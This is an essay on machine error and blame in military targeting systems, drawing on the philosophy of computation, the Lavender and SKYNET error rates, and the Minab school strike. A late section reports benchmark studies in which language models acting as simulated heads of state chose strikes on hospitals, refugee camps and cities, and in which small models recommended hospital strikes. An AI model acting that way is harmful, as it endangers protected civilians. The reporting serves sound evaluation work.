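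The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how easily Piccinini's account runs into the first problem. It explains that, on this account, a malfunctioning computer that gives the wrong output has "simply failed to compute", or at least failed to complete its computation correctly. Only the second description allows for miscomputation.

Fresco and Shagrir examine possible ways of avoiding the dilemma, and the earlier work on function suggests a few. One could say that a broken adding machine is still an adding machine, just as a worn-out brake is still a brake. This is true, and it explains how a thing can malfunction by keeping a function that it fails to perform. It doesn't yet explain miscomputation, because a brake that does nothing isn't braking at all, even badly.

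Another possibility is to treat computing as a process that can start well and go wrong. A machine that carries out nine steps of a ten-step addition correctly and gets the last one wrong was plausibly adding until then. This view works for sudden breakdowns but not for the factorial program that adds where it should multiply, because that program was never computing factorials.

Tucker's separation does better, particularly in the version he sketches at the end of his paper, which he calls quasi-individualism. On this version, a system computes only if computing is one of its functions. Its internal organisation determines which function it computes, and outside standards determine which one it *should* compute. The faulty calculator meets the general requirement because it is for computing and does compute something, but it fails the specific requirement because it should have added. The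 dilemma arises only if a single norm has to determine both whether a system computes and what it should compute.

This seems to avoid the problem, but it assumes that a machine's internal organisation can settle which function it computes, which Kripke denied. Stabler's list of physical conditions gives some reason to think that it can. This approach also gives purpose a smaller role than Piccinini did, because purpose now sets the standard without determining what the machine is doing. Shagrir would presumably not object, as he already doubted that function was what an account of computing lacked.

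The dilemma matters less to an inquiry into a strike than most of the other disputes do. Even if Fresco and Shagrir are right that norm-based accounts can't explain miscomputation, a system can still fail to do what it is for. If a faulty memory cell makes a detector mark a clinic as a target, the detector has failed, and the engineers have to make the same repair whether or not it was "computing" at the time.

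### Whose purpose gives a machine its function

The heart has a function that nobody planned, but most defenders of this view do not claim the same of targeting software. It would help the view a great deal if they were right to claim it, because the standard of error would then not depend on any human purpose. Floridi and colleagues write that with artefacts there is always some agent in the background, whether a designer or a user. Piccinini's 2015 book, as Tucker describes it, ties the functions of organisms roughly to survival and those of artefacts to the goals of designers or users. Buda and Primiero describe a later scheme of levels in which the designer's intention is a separate level.

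People's purposes also help determine the function of a vision model built by machine learning, even though no engineer chooses the millions of numbers inside it. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly and keeps the changes that improve the model's score on labelled examples, a little like natural selection. One could then say that the model's function is whatever earned it a good score, which is matching the labels. But people chose both the labels and the scoring method. If they had labelled milk lorries as launchers, a model that did the same would be working properly.

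The view therefore cannot replace human purposes as the source of the standard. But it does correct the idea Buechner defended, that someone must simply stipulate what a machine computes. A function depends on purposes that people had at particular times, so people can investigate it and be wrong about it. If a minister announces after a strike that the software was only ever a filing aid, that doesn't change what its designers built it to do or how its operators were using it.

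An object's structure also limits the functions people can give it. Tucker notes that a rock could serve as a paperweight, but nobody can give it the function of running the video game Minecraft, because its structure rules that out. A similar limit should apply to targeting software. If the software relies on phone records, and those records cannot distinguish fighters from bakers, an army doesn't give it the function of finding fighters by writing that into the contract. The mistake then lies with whoever believed the software could do it.

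The view is weakest on tools whose use has gradually changed. History gives no obvious cut-off for when a system acquires a new function, which could be the first day an officer uses it to choose targets, a year later, or when a general signs an order. While the use is changing, it may be unclear whether a bad output is a malfunction or a misuse.

### Being at fault and being to blame

A machine that fails to perform its function can be at fault in the sense that its failure helps explain the harm. A doctor may similarly record heart failure as the cause of a death without blaming the heart. "The software made an error" can also be true without implying blame. Software that labels photographs could not have taken more care or refused the job, and it cannot account for its errors at an inquiry.

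Finding the faulty part also does not identify the person responsible. Suppose that a launcher's coordinates shifted because a memory cell overheated, and a missile hit a farmhouse. Engineers can establish this from the hardware. Perhaps a technician ignored a broken fan, or a commander ordered the unit to keep running after a temperature warning. Perhaps everyone did what they reasonably could and the cell failed anyway. To tell these cases apart, investigators have to find out what each person knew and could have done, which they cannot learn by examining the memory cell.

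## The view that every machine error is someone's mistake or a broken part

Both sides so far have agreed that a machine can make an error, but have disagreed about where the standard for error comes from. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst denies that machines make computational errors. He argues that when a computer gives a wrong output, either a person has made a mistake or hardware has broken, and neither is an error in computing.

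He thinks the word "miscomputation" is fine in casual use. But he thinks it is unhelpful to give a programming error and a worn component the same name, because they need different diagnoses and repairs.

### Mistakes that belong to people

The first step of the argument deals with errors of design, manufacture, programming and use, which cover four of Piccinini's five standards. If a programmer swaps latitude and longitude, the processor carries out the instruction exactly as written. The mistake is the programmer's, because the instruction is bad only relative to what the programmer wanted, and nothing in the processor makes it good or bad. Likewise, it is the operator's mistake, not the system's, to feed night images into a daylight system. If a factory fits the wrong chip, the product either doesn't compute at all or correctly computes something the designer never wanted.

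Dewhurst quotes Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. People twice asked Babbage whether the right answers would come out if someone put in the wrong figures, and he could not understand how anyone could be so confused. The outdated database entry for the school at Minab was a wrong figure of this kind.

This step is not very controversial. Fresco and Primiero had already argued that a computing system itself can make only errors of functioning. Dewhurst took a similar position in 2014, though he still counted some physical breakdowns as miscomputations. By 2020 he no longer counted those either.

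### The gate that drifts from AND to OR

Some breakdowns are easy to classify because the computer has stopped computing, as when it catches fire or, in Tucker's example, its battery dies. A damaged part that still turns inputs into outputs, such as Dewhurst's example of a logic gate whose sensitivity has changed, is harder to classify.

Say the gate adds the voltages on its two inputs and outputs a 1 if the total is above a threshold. An input of 5 volts stands for 1, and 0 volts stands for 0. With a threshold of 7 volts, the gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Then heat damage lowers the threshold to 3 volts. One input is now enough, and the gate computes OR.

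| Inputs | Total voltage | Output before damage (AND) | Output after damage (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In a launcher detector, this gate might flag a vehicle only if it has a launcher's shape *and* emits a launcher's radio signal. After the damage, the detector would flag any lorry shaped like a launcher. Trials that used only real launchers and empty fields would not reveal the problem, because the damage does not change the top and bottom rows of the table.

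Most people would say the gate now gets two of the four cases wrong. Dewhurst says it is damaged but correctly computes OR. On his account, a gate can follow only the rule built into its physical structure, because it has no access to what its designer wanted. When the structure changes, so does the rule, and the output still fits it.

He considers the reply that the gate miscomputes because it now computes something other than what its designer made it for. He grants that calling this a miscomputation would be fairly harmless, but thinks it misplaces the fault, which lies in the initial specification of the rule and not in the computing. That answer suits a badly designed gate better than one that had a good initial structure and then drifted.

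Dewhurst is also closer to Tucker than his title suggests. Both would say that the gate computes OR and that its designer wanted AND. Only Tucker calls the mismatch a miscomputation, but an engineer would replace the gate either way.

A more serious difficulty is that Dewhurst has taken the standard out of computing but still needs it to say which parts are damaged. An engineer who wanted an OR gate might deliberately lower the threshold to 3 volts, and the result would be physically identical to the damaged gate. The damaged gate counts as damaged only because somebody wanted it to stay an AND gate. Dewhurst nearly admits this when he discusses computer viruses. A virus makes the infected computer malfunction from its owner's point of view but works perfectly from its writer's, so he thinks there may be no clear answer about whether anything has malfunctioned.

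### Why a copy of a program cannot wear out

Floridi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about software by comparing it with ordinary artefacts. They divide malfunctions into two kinds. A thing *dysfunctions* if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect from things of its type. A car's starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the engine. A thing *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their example is a gas oven that cooked well but scorched the floor because its makers had left out a heat shield.

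A side effect counts as a misfunction only if it is avoidable. A petrol car's pollution isn't a misfunction, because every comparable petrol car pollutes too. This could change as cleaner cars become available at a similar cost.

Dysfunction depends on a comparison with other things of the same type, and software differs in this respect. The paper's example is a factorial program with two instructions. The first returns 1 if the input is 0, and the second returns n multiplied by the factorial of n − 1 for any other number n.

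Every intact copy of this program contains the same instructions. Unlike starter motors from the same factory, one copy can't be worse than the others unless something has happened to the disk or memory that holds it, which is a hardware problem. If all the copies give a wrong answer, the fault is in the design. This program has a design fault because its definition accepts any whole number, including negative ones. Given −1, it tries to find the factorial of −2, then −3, and so on, usually until it runs out of memory and crashes.

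Floridi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a programmer who means to multiply x and y but writes x + y. They say that each copy should be judged as an addition program, and that it works as one. If the fault comes from the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, the compiler's design is to blame.

They treat harmful side effects similarly. In 2008, an update to the online game EVE Online stopped thousands of computers from starting because it used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file the operating system needed to start. Since every copy of the update had the same flaw, there were no normal copies to compare it with. They allow only that a whole program can misfunction compared with a rival, as when one word processor restarts during a task that another handles without trouble. An army could apply this test to a detector that finds launchers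 but also flags ambulances. If a comparable detector doesn't flag ambulances, the first one misfunctions.

### The burden on software engineers

Floridi and colleagues conclude that when software appears to malfunction, typically "only the designer can be deemed responsible". A brake manufacturer can blame rust, a bad batch of steel or a garage that never changed the pads, but software engineers have no such excuses because code doesn't wear out. The engineering blog Entropic Thoughts similarly argues that an accident may reveal a design flaw that was there all along.

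If this is right, software engineers carry more responsibility than the makers of other artefacts. De Haas and Houkes (2025) identify this consequence in *Can’t Software Malfunction?* and reject the argument behind it. They find that the argument assumes engineers have complete control over what a machine does and exert this control through a self-contained unit of software.

Engineers can write every rule in a program without knowing everything that follows from those rules. The idea of complete control is still common, however. *Agentic Software* (2026) defines traditional software as a system whose decision rules human engineers must write in full before it receives any input. In The Atlantic's *The Coming Software Apocalypse* (2017), Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at MIT, recalls that engineers could once test electromechanical systems exhaustively. Even a small program can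 have too many possible inputs for that. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and a computer testing a billion pairs a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. De Haas and Houkes argue that software is now too complex for any technique to reliably find every fault.

There is good reason not to blame engineers for a flaw that nobody could have found, but it is still a flaw in the design.

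Their objection to self-containedness is more serious. The factorial program, written in C, can give different answers on different working machines, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes programmers as writing for any machine, without considering the particular one that will run the program. For 13, the program returns 6,227,020,800 on most modern Linux computers. On Windows it typically returns 1,932,053,504, because C's "long" whole numbers have only 32 bits there, too few to hold the correct answer.

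Floridi and colleagues could reply that a careful programmer would have allowed for this. That is reasonable for a program with two instructions, but much less so for a targeting system built from many suppliers' code and running on an operating system that someone else updates. De Haas and Houkes argue that so many people now help make and run software that it can perform badly without any hardware failure or design error. A notice on de Haas's project site, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), adds that there is generally no single answer to what failed, why, or who could have foreseen it.

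*Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017) recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in less than 45 minutes in August 2012. The firm had reused an old software switch for a new purpose and installed the new version on every server except one. When staff turned the switch on, the remaining server ran outdated code and issued millions of erroneous trades. One could blame whoever reused the switch, whoever missed the server, or whoever took so long to shut it down. The case counts against the claim that only the designer is responsible, but it is compatible with Dewhurst's view, which allows for mistakes by users and for blame shared among several people.

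Some failures come from false assumptions about the world outside the computer. As *tl;dr* (2024) points out, a self-driving car may crash if its developers' assumptions about its surroundings are wrong, however thoroughly they have checked its software against the specification. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks* (2008), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that errors in specification and management matter much more for most systems than faulty code. If he is right, an inquiry that examines only the programmers' work will usually miss the main cause.

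### When no engineer wrote the rule

Machine learning makes it harder still to trace a failure to a designer. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", the villain's land in *The Lord of the Rings*. It had learned this from the writing of some Ukrainians who called Russia "Mordor" after it annexed Crimea, not from a rule written by an engineer.

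Petricek has a class of imaginary students argue about whether this was an error. One suggests that if the training data are just an input, like numbers typed into a calculator, then the program was fine and the data were bad. But if Google had to change its algorithm to fix the problem, the mistake was in the design. Another student objects that this would make the kind of error depend on how Google repaired it, which is strange because the translation was already wrong before the repair.

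On Dewhurst's view, someone must have made a mistake unless a part broke. The Ukrainians who wrote "Mordor" made no mistake, since they were mocking Russia and not training a translator. The best candidate is Google's decision to train its translator on such text without filtering it. But this is a different kind of mistake from writing + instead of ×, because nobody could find it by reading the code, and it may have seemed sensible at the time.

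Engineers can still make ordinary mistakes with learned systems. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists many, including a badly chosen loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the model is during training. If the formula doesn't capture what the engineers want, training will improve the wrong thing. Some faults, such as poorly chosen training settings, cause no crash or error message. In *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, Nakajima (2019) explains that these are hard to catch because nobody knows in advance what the trained model should look like, so engineers judge it indirectly, by how well it predicts. He proposes looking for distortions inside the model as signs of hidden faults in the code that trained it, and demonstrates the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

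It is also unclear what counts as a broken part in a learned system. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Hurshman that the inner parts of an opaque neural network get no function from its engineers' intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about how those parts work. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea. Because the plates help it survive, forming them is the minerals' function. By the same reasoning, a part of a network that helps it tell launchers from lorries has that function even if nobody knows the part exists, and it malfunctions if it stops helping.

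Some wrong outputs fit neither of Dewhurst's categories. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, as Abraham's sources said, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list did not belong there. If the officers in charge knew the error rate and accepted it, the system did what they expected. The errors then resulted from the officers' choice, possibly an appalling one, and not from a slip or a broken part. An inquiry that looks only for mistakes could overlook that choice.

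*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how people can escape blame for such choices. It draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who observed that people speak of software bugs as "natural hazards". In machine learning, many experts don't call a misclassification a bug, because some errors are normal in any statistical method. But once better tools exist, an error rate that used to be considered unavoidable may be evidence of negligence.

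The same is becoming true of ordinary code now that AI agents write some of it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) argues that intent, specification, verification and responsibility therefore make up a larger share of the cost of changing software. An engineer who didn't write a faulty line may still have requested the code or approved it.

### What investigators would look for

If a detector labels a fire engine as a missile launcher and an aircraft destroys it, investigators would start in different places depending on which of the three views of machine error they held.

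| View | Why the label was wrong | Where investigators would start |
|---|---|---|
| Human purposes set the standard | People wanted the system to label only launchers. | Contracts, orders and test criteria from before the strike, to establish who wanted what |
| Function sets the standard | The system failed to do what it is for. | The history of its design and use, and the level at which it failed |
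| Machines make no computational errors | A person made a mistake or a part broke. | The hardware, then the decisions of designers, programmers, suppliers and operators |

In practice, a competent inquiry would do all of this, and the order might not matter much unless the hardware turned out to be sound and everyone seemed to have acted reasonably. In that case, investigators who held either of the first two views could still report that the system had made an error. Those who were sure that every error is a broken part or somebody's mistake would have to keep looking for a culprit, and the easiest one to find is the operator who approved the target.

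## How a system can calculate correctly and still name the wrong target

A system that learns from data will give some wrong answers even if its hardware is sound and nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a fighter and a baker have identical phone records. A program that works only from phone records must give them the same score, so it will be wrong about one of them. Statisticians call this part of the error irreducible, because no better program could remove it without different data.

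In *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Manganini (2025) adds that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, because it acquires its rule for telling fighters from civilians through training. In practice, a buyer may have little besides error rates to judge the model by, and these are easy to misread.

### Base rates and thresholds in an invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A region has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are combatants. A system gives every adult a score and flags everyone above a threshold. The first threshold its operators try flags 90% of the combatants and 1% of everyone else.

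The system flags 9,000 combatants and 9,900 other people, because 1% of 990,000 is 9,900. Only 48% of the people it flags are combatants, yet it has classified 989,100 of the million adults correctly, or 98.9%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 98.9% and leave out the 48%.

Even the 98.9% is less impressive than it looks. Because 99% of the adults are not combatants, a program that flagged nobody would be right 99% of the time.

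Now the operators raise the threshold, and the system flags 60% of combatants and 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Other people flagged | 9,900 | 990 |
| Combatants missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Adults classified correctly | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Combatants among those flagged | 48% | 86% |

The higher threshold takes 8,910 non-combatants off the list but misses 3,000 more combatants, a ratio of about three to one. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to the people on the list. The lower one may be sensible if an analyst only opens a file on each person, but it is very hard to defend if each person is likely to be bombed. The software computed every score as specified at both settings, and a person chose the threshold.

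The result also depends on the base rate, the share of combatants in the population. If p is the base rate, s the share of combatants that the system flags and f the share of other people that it flags, then:

share of flagged people who are combatants = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

At the lower threshold, the system flags 90% of combatants (s = 0.9) and 1% of civilians (f = 0.01). If one adult in ten is a combatant, 91% of the people flagged are combatants. If one in a thousand is, the figure drops to 8%. So an army could test its system in a district where fighters are common, get good results, and then use it in a quiet town where most of the people it flags are civilians. This calculation optimistically assumes that s and f are the same in both places.

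### A search through 55 million phones

The US National Security Agency faced the same arithmetic problem in 2012. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the agency's slides about an experiment to find al-Qaeda couriers from their phone use and travel. The agency had records for about 55 million phones in Pakistan and knew of seven that belonged to couriers.

Analysts withheld each of the seven couriers in turn, trained a classifier to distinguish the other six from a random sample of phones, and checked whether it could find the one they had withheld. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that 0.18% of 55 million people is about 99,000.

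The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, which is still 4,400 phones wrongly flagged. If Pakistan had 100 couriers (another invented number) and the classifier found half of them, about one flagged phone in 90 would belong to a courier.

The test was also rather weak. It included only seven known couriers, so missing one more would raise the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The analysts had to assume that the randomly chosen phones did not belong to couriers, which was probably true of nearly all of them. They were encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, but this shows only that the classifier's results partly matched the agency's existing suspicions.

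Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. A journalist who reports on militants may well travel much like a courier. The analysts had built the classifier to find phones that behaved like a courier's, and this phone did. The slides describe a search for phones to monitor, and they don't record any strike based on the results.

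### What Lavender's 10% error rate means

Abraham's sources said Lavender, the Israeli program that scores people in Gaza, was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army disputes their account of how it used the program. Even if the figure is accurate, what it means depends on how the army arrived at it.

According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found it was right about 90% of them, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. So the 10% is the share of errors *among the people flagged*. In the invented example, the corresponding figures are 52% and 14%, not 1% and 0.1%.

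The distinction greatly changes how the figure sounds. If 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there by mistake, they were 10% of the list but only about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

It is less clear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes that the other 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing, but the check he describes was for "affiliation with Hamas", a broader category because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its civil defence service. Suppose 90 of every 100 people flagged were affiliated with Hamas, and 15 of those 90 were clerks or rescue workers. The error rate would then be 10% for affiliation and 25% for membership of an armed force. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped without drawing a salary, counted as an operative, and called the boundary vague.

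Manganini argues that a system works correctly when the demands of its various users converge. This test is troubling here because a rescue worker flagged as a target is not a user of the system. However, Manganini counts policymakers as users, and they could insist on the legal definition of a combatant.

The error estimate also depends on the threshold for marking people. A senior officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold", so the number of people marked kept changing. The people added on those days were probably misidentified more often. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% gives the true number of errors only if the checkers drew their sample at about the threshold that produced the 37,000, which nobody has established.

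Random variation in the sample matters less than what evidence the checkers used. If they examined 300 people, the true error rate was probably between about 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. But if they looked at the same phone data that Lavender had used, they could easily have repeated its mistakes.

The figure also excludes militants Lavender missed and mistakes that happened after it had flagged someone, which could lead the army to bomb the wrong person even when the name on the list was right. According to the same senior officer, if a militant had given his phone to his son or an older brother, the army would bomb that person at home with his family.

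The army could hardly have taken an error rate directly from its training data. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), the likely method is "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data include many people whose status nobody has decided. Some of them may be militants, so when the system flags one, it may have made a mistake or correctly identified a militant. Telling which requires a manual check or an assumption about the base rate. Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* instead describes the training as ordinary supervised learning with labelled data, and outsiders cannot determine which description is correct without access to the program.

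The senior officer said he trusted the statistical approach more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He has a point, because an error rate can only be judged against the alternative, and grieving soldiers make mistakes too. But no public figures show how often human analysts were wrong about the same people. The comparison would also have to include the number of people marked. Before this war, the army marked a few dozen senior commanders this way, and a 10% error rate on a list of 50 means five people wrongly marked.

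RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that any model like Lavender will occasionally make mistakes, but criticizes the apparent lack of a process for correcting it while the army was using it. Expecting some errors does not excuse that, because an army that knows some of its targets are wrong has a reason to keep looking for the mistakes.

### Who could have prevented the error

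*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) groups the sources of bias into three broad categories: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. An inquiry would need a finer division, because it has to find the people who could have acted differently. The examples in this table are imaginary.

| Source of the error | Example | Who could have prevented it |
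|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A phone is still registered to a fighter who sold it last year. | The staff who maintain the records, and the managers who set no date for reviewing them |
| Bad labels | The "combatants" in the training data include ambulance drivers. | Whoever compiled the data, and the officer who defined the term |
| A poor proxy | The system gives points for changing address often, which in wartime picks out displaced families. | The designers, and the intelligence staff who advised them |
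| Changed conditions | The system learned from peacetime calls, but now everybody phones relatives at night. | The testers, and the commander who kept using it without a new test |
| Threshold | A commander lowers it because the list has run out. | That commander, and any superior who demanded more targets |
| Misuse | A unit bombs people on a list that was meant to tell analysts whom to investigate. | The unit's officers, and whoever approved the new use |

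One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Labelling such people as militants does more damage than a single false entry, because the program learns that people who communicate like rescue workers resemble militants and then raises the scores of other civilians who communicate the same way. A reviewer might catch one of these errors, but only the people who prepared the data could have prevented all of them.

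Proxies can fail when conditions change. After ordering the north of Gaza to evacuate, the Israeli army used phone locations to estimate how many people had left each of 620 blocks. Human Rights Watch argues that cell tower data is too imprecise for this purpose, and that power cuts and damage to the phone network made it less reliable still. When a phone's battery dies, it disappears from the network as if its owner had left. A program could therefore count the remaining phones correctly and show a block as nearly empty while families were still there. Preventing this error would have taken no technical skill. Israel had cut the power lines itself, and its officers could have asked how that would affect the count.

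In May 2024, Human Rights Watch also found data on the army's evacuation website that apparently came from the same kind of system. The population figures in the data matched a census about ten years old, so they appear clearly out of date, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the army had used the data for.

Overall error rates can also hide much higher rates for some groups. Suppose the 990,000 non-combatants in the invented example include 20,000 police officers and ambulance crew, whose radios and night shifts make them look like fighters. If the system flags a fifth of them, they account for 4,000 of the 9,900 false flags. Everyone else has about a 0.6% chance of being flagged, and the overall rate is still 1%. Blanchard and Bruun call such skewed performance "bias" when it leads to unjustifiably different treatment. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken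 to address bias in military AI*, argue that such bias tends to appear in subtler ways than policy debates suggest. Testers can find the bias in this example only if they calculate the error rate for each group separately.

A system can also give the right answer for a bad reason. A detector might, for example, recognise launchers by the sand they stand on. Manganini calls this an error of justification and cites a real classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the photographs. Researchers found the problem by examining which parts of each picture influenced the answer. Developers could do the same with a targeting system before an army relies on it.

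### Testing language models on military decisions

In principle, researchers can check a classifier's answer against the truth, because a person either is or is not a combatant. A language model's advice is harder to evaluate because a commander who asks how to respond to an air attack may have several good options, and experts may disagree about which is best. Researchers have therefore tested whether models avoid certain bad answers, especially those that break the laws of war.

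In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) placed three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, in simulated conflicts. In each simulation, six copies of the same model governed six fictional nations for 14 turns. On every turn, each copy chose up to three actions from 30 options ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, 10 each for the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

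Five items on the menu were strikes on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Another five were on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power station. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three historical attacks. The numbers ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a city.

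| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |

All three models chose civilian targets, and the expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini.

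As with Lavender, the choice of denominator affects how large the problem looks. Six nations taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions per simulation, so LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4% of the actions it could take. That is still alarming, because the menu clearly listed what each target was, and no false record led the model to mistake a hospital for a barracks.

The design probably encouraged aggression, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the available options were strikes. The study also had no human comparison group, so the results show that the models differ from one another but not that they are worse than officers. The models played heads of state with nobody to overrule them, whereas a decision support system advises a person. Newer models have since replaced all three.

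In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. They discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorized in training. Three experts in military law turned legal principles into checklists, and three language models then graded each answer against them by majority vote. A model's compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that its recommendations met.

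Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. The three large models with openly available weights scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and sometimes recommended direct strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%.

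Compressing the small models made them even worse. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely so that it fits on cheaper hardware. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama 3.2 from 16 bits per number to 4, its compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. If an army tested the full version but installed the compressed one in a vehicle, the test score would no longer apply.

How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

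The three judges were also among the nine models tested, and two of them took first and second place. The checklists and the majority vote limit favouritism but don't rule it out. A high compliance score also doesn't show that a target is a real military target. If a scenario describes a clinic as a barracks, a model can recommend bombing it and satisfy every item on the list. A separate test by Li and colleagues came closer to this problem by replacing facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

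### Whether the scores assume an intention

Neither test requires assumptions about what a model intended. Drinkall explicitly evaluates the models' decisions, not their internal reasoning. A strike on a refugee camp counts against the model whatever reasoning produced it. The standard comes from the law and the people who wrote the checklists.

Li and colleagues also measured how often each model mentioned the legal constraints that applied, and found that models which did so more often also complied more often. They conclude from this that most violations come from a failure to recognise constraints rather than from "deliberate rule-breaking".

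The correlation supports the simpler claim that models which state the rules more often also follow them more often. Stronger models may just be better at both. A model can also comply with a rule without mentioning it, because its plan may happen to go nowhere near the hospital. All nine models scored higher on following the rules than on mentioning them.

The word "deliberate" adds a claim about the model's aims that researchers cannot test with the scores. They could get closer to the cause by counting the plans that mention a protected site but still recommend attacking it. Even a high count wouldn't show that the model intended to break the law, because a model can write a conclusion that contradicts its premises without intending anything.

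## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The Pentagon's records listed the building as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. The building was entered in the Maven Smart System under that label, and the system included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Most of what the public knows about how this happened comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

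### How the records fell behind

The label had once been right. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the Guard base as parts of one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. The Los Angeles Times dates the completed walls and entrances to about 2017, and describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

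The school was one of more than 30 called Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") that served families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some pupils were children of officers at the base next door, and others were local children. All of them were civilians, including the officers' children.

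An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst noted it in a digital tool not linked to the military's main targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years without correcting the entry.

The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in updates. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office described it as "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, MARS, is years late. The Pentagon now uses both, but the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. At least two systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB, so the 2019 remark was probably not the only one lost.

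MIDB also holds the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Cuts to the centre then stopped its work on updating the list.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, after the soccer pitch and the painted walls had appeared. The label was badly out of date, but a close look at even the old pictures may well have shown a school.

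### Planning in a hurry

Once a building is in the database, analysts may not review it again until someone considers striking it, according to a former senior defence official cited in a report that Reader Supported News republished as *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Updating old entries therefore depends heavily on the time available before a war. As relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the military began updating several thousand old targets there and needed more than a year to finish the critical ones.

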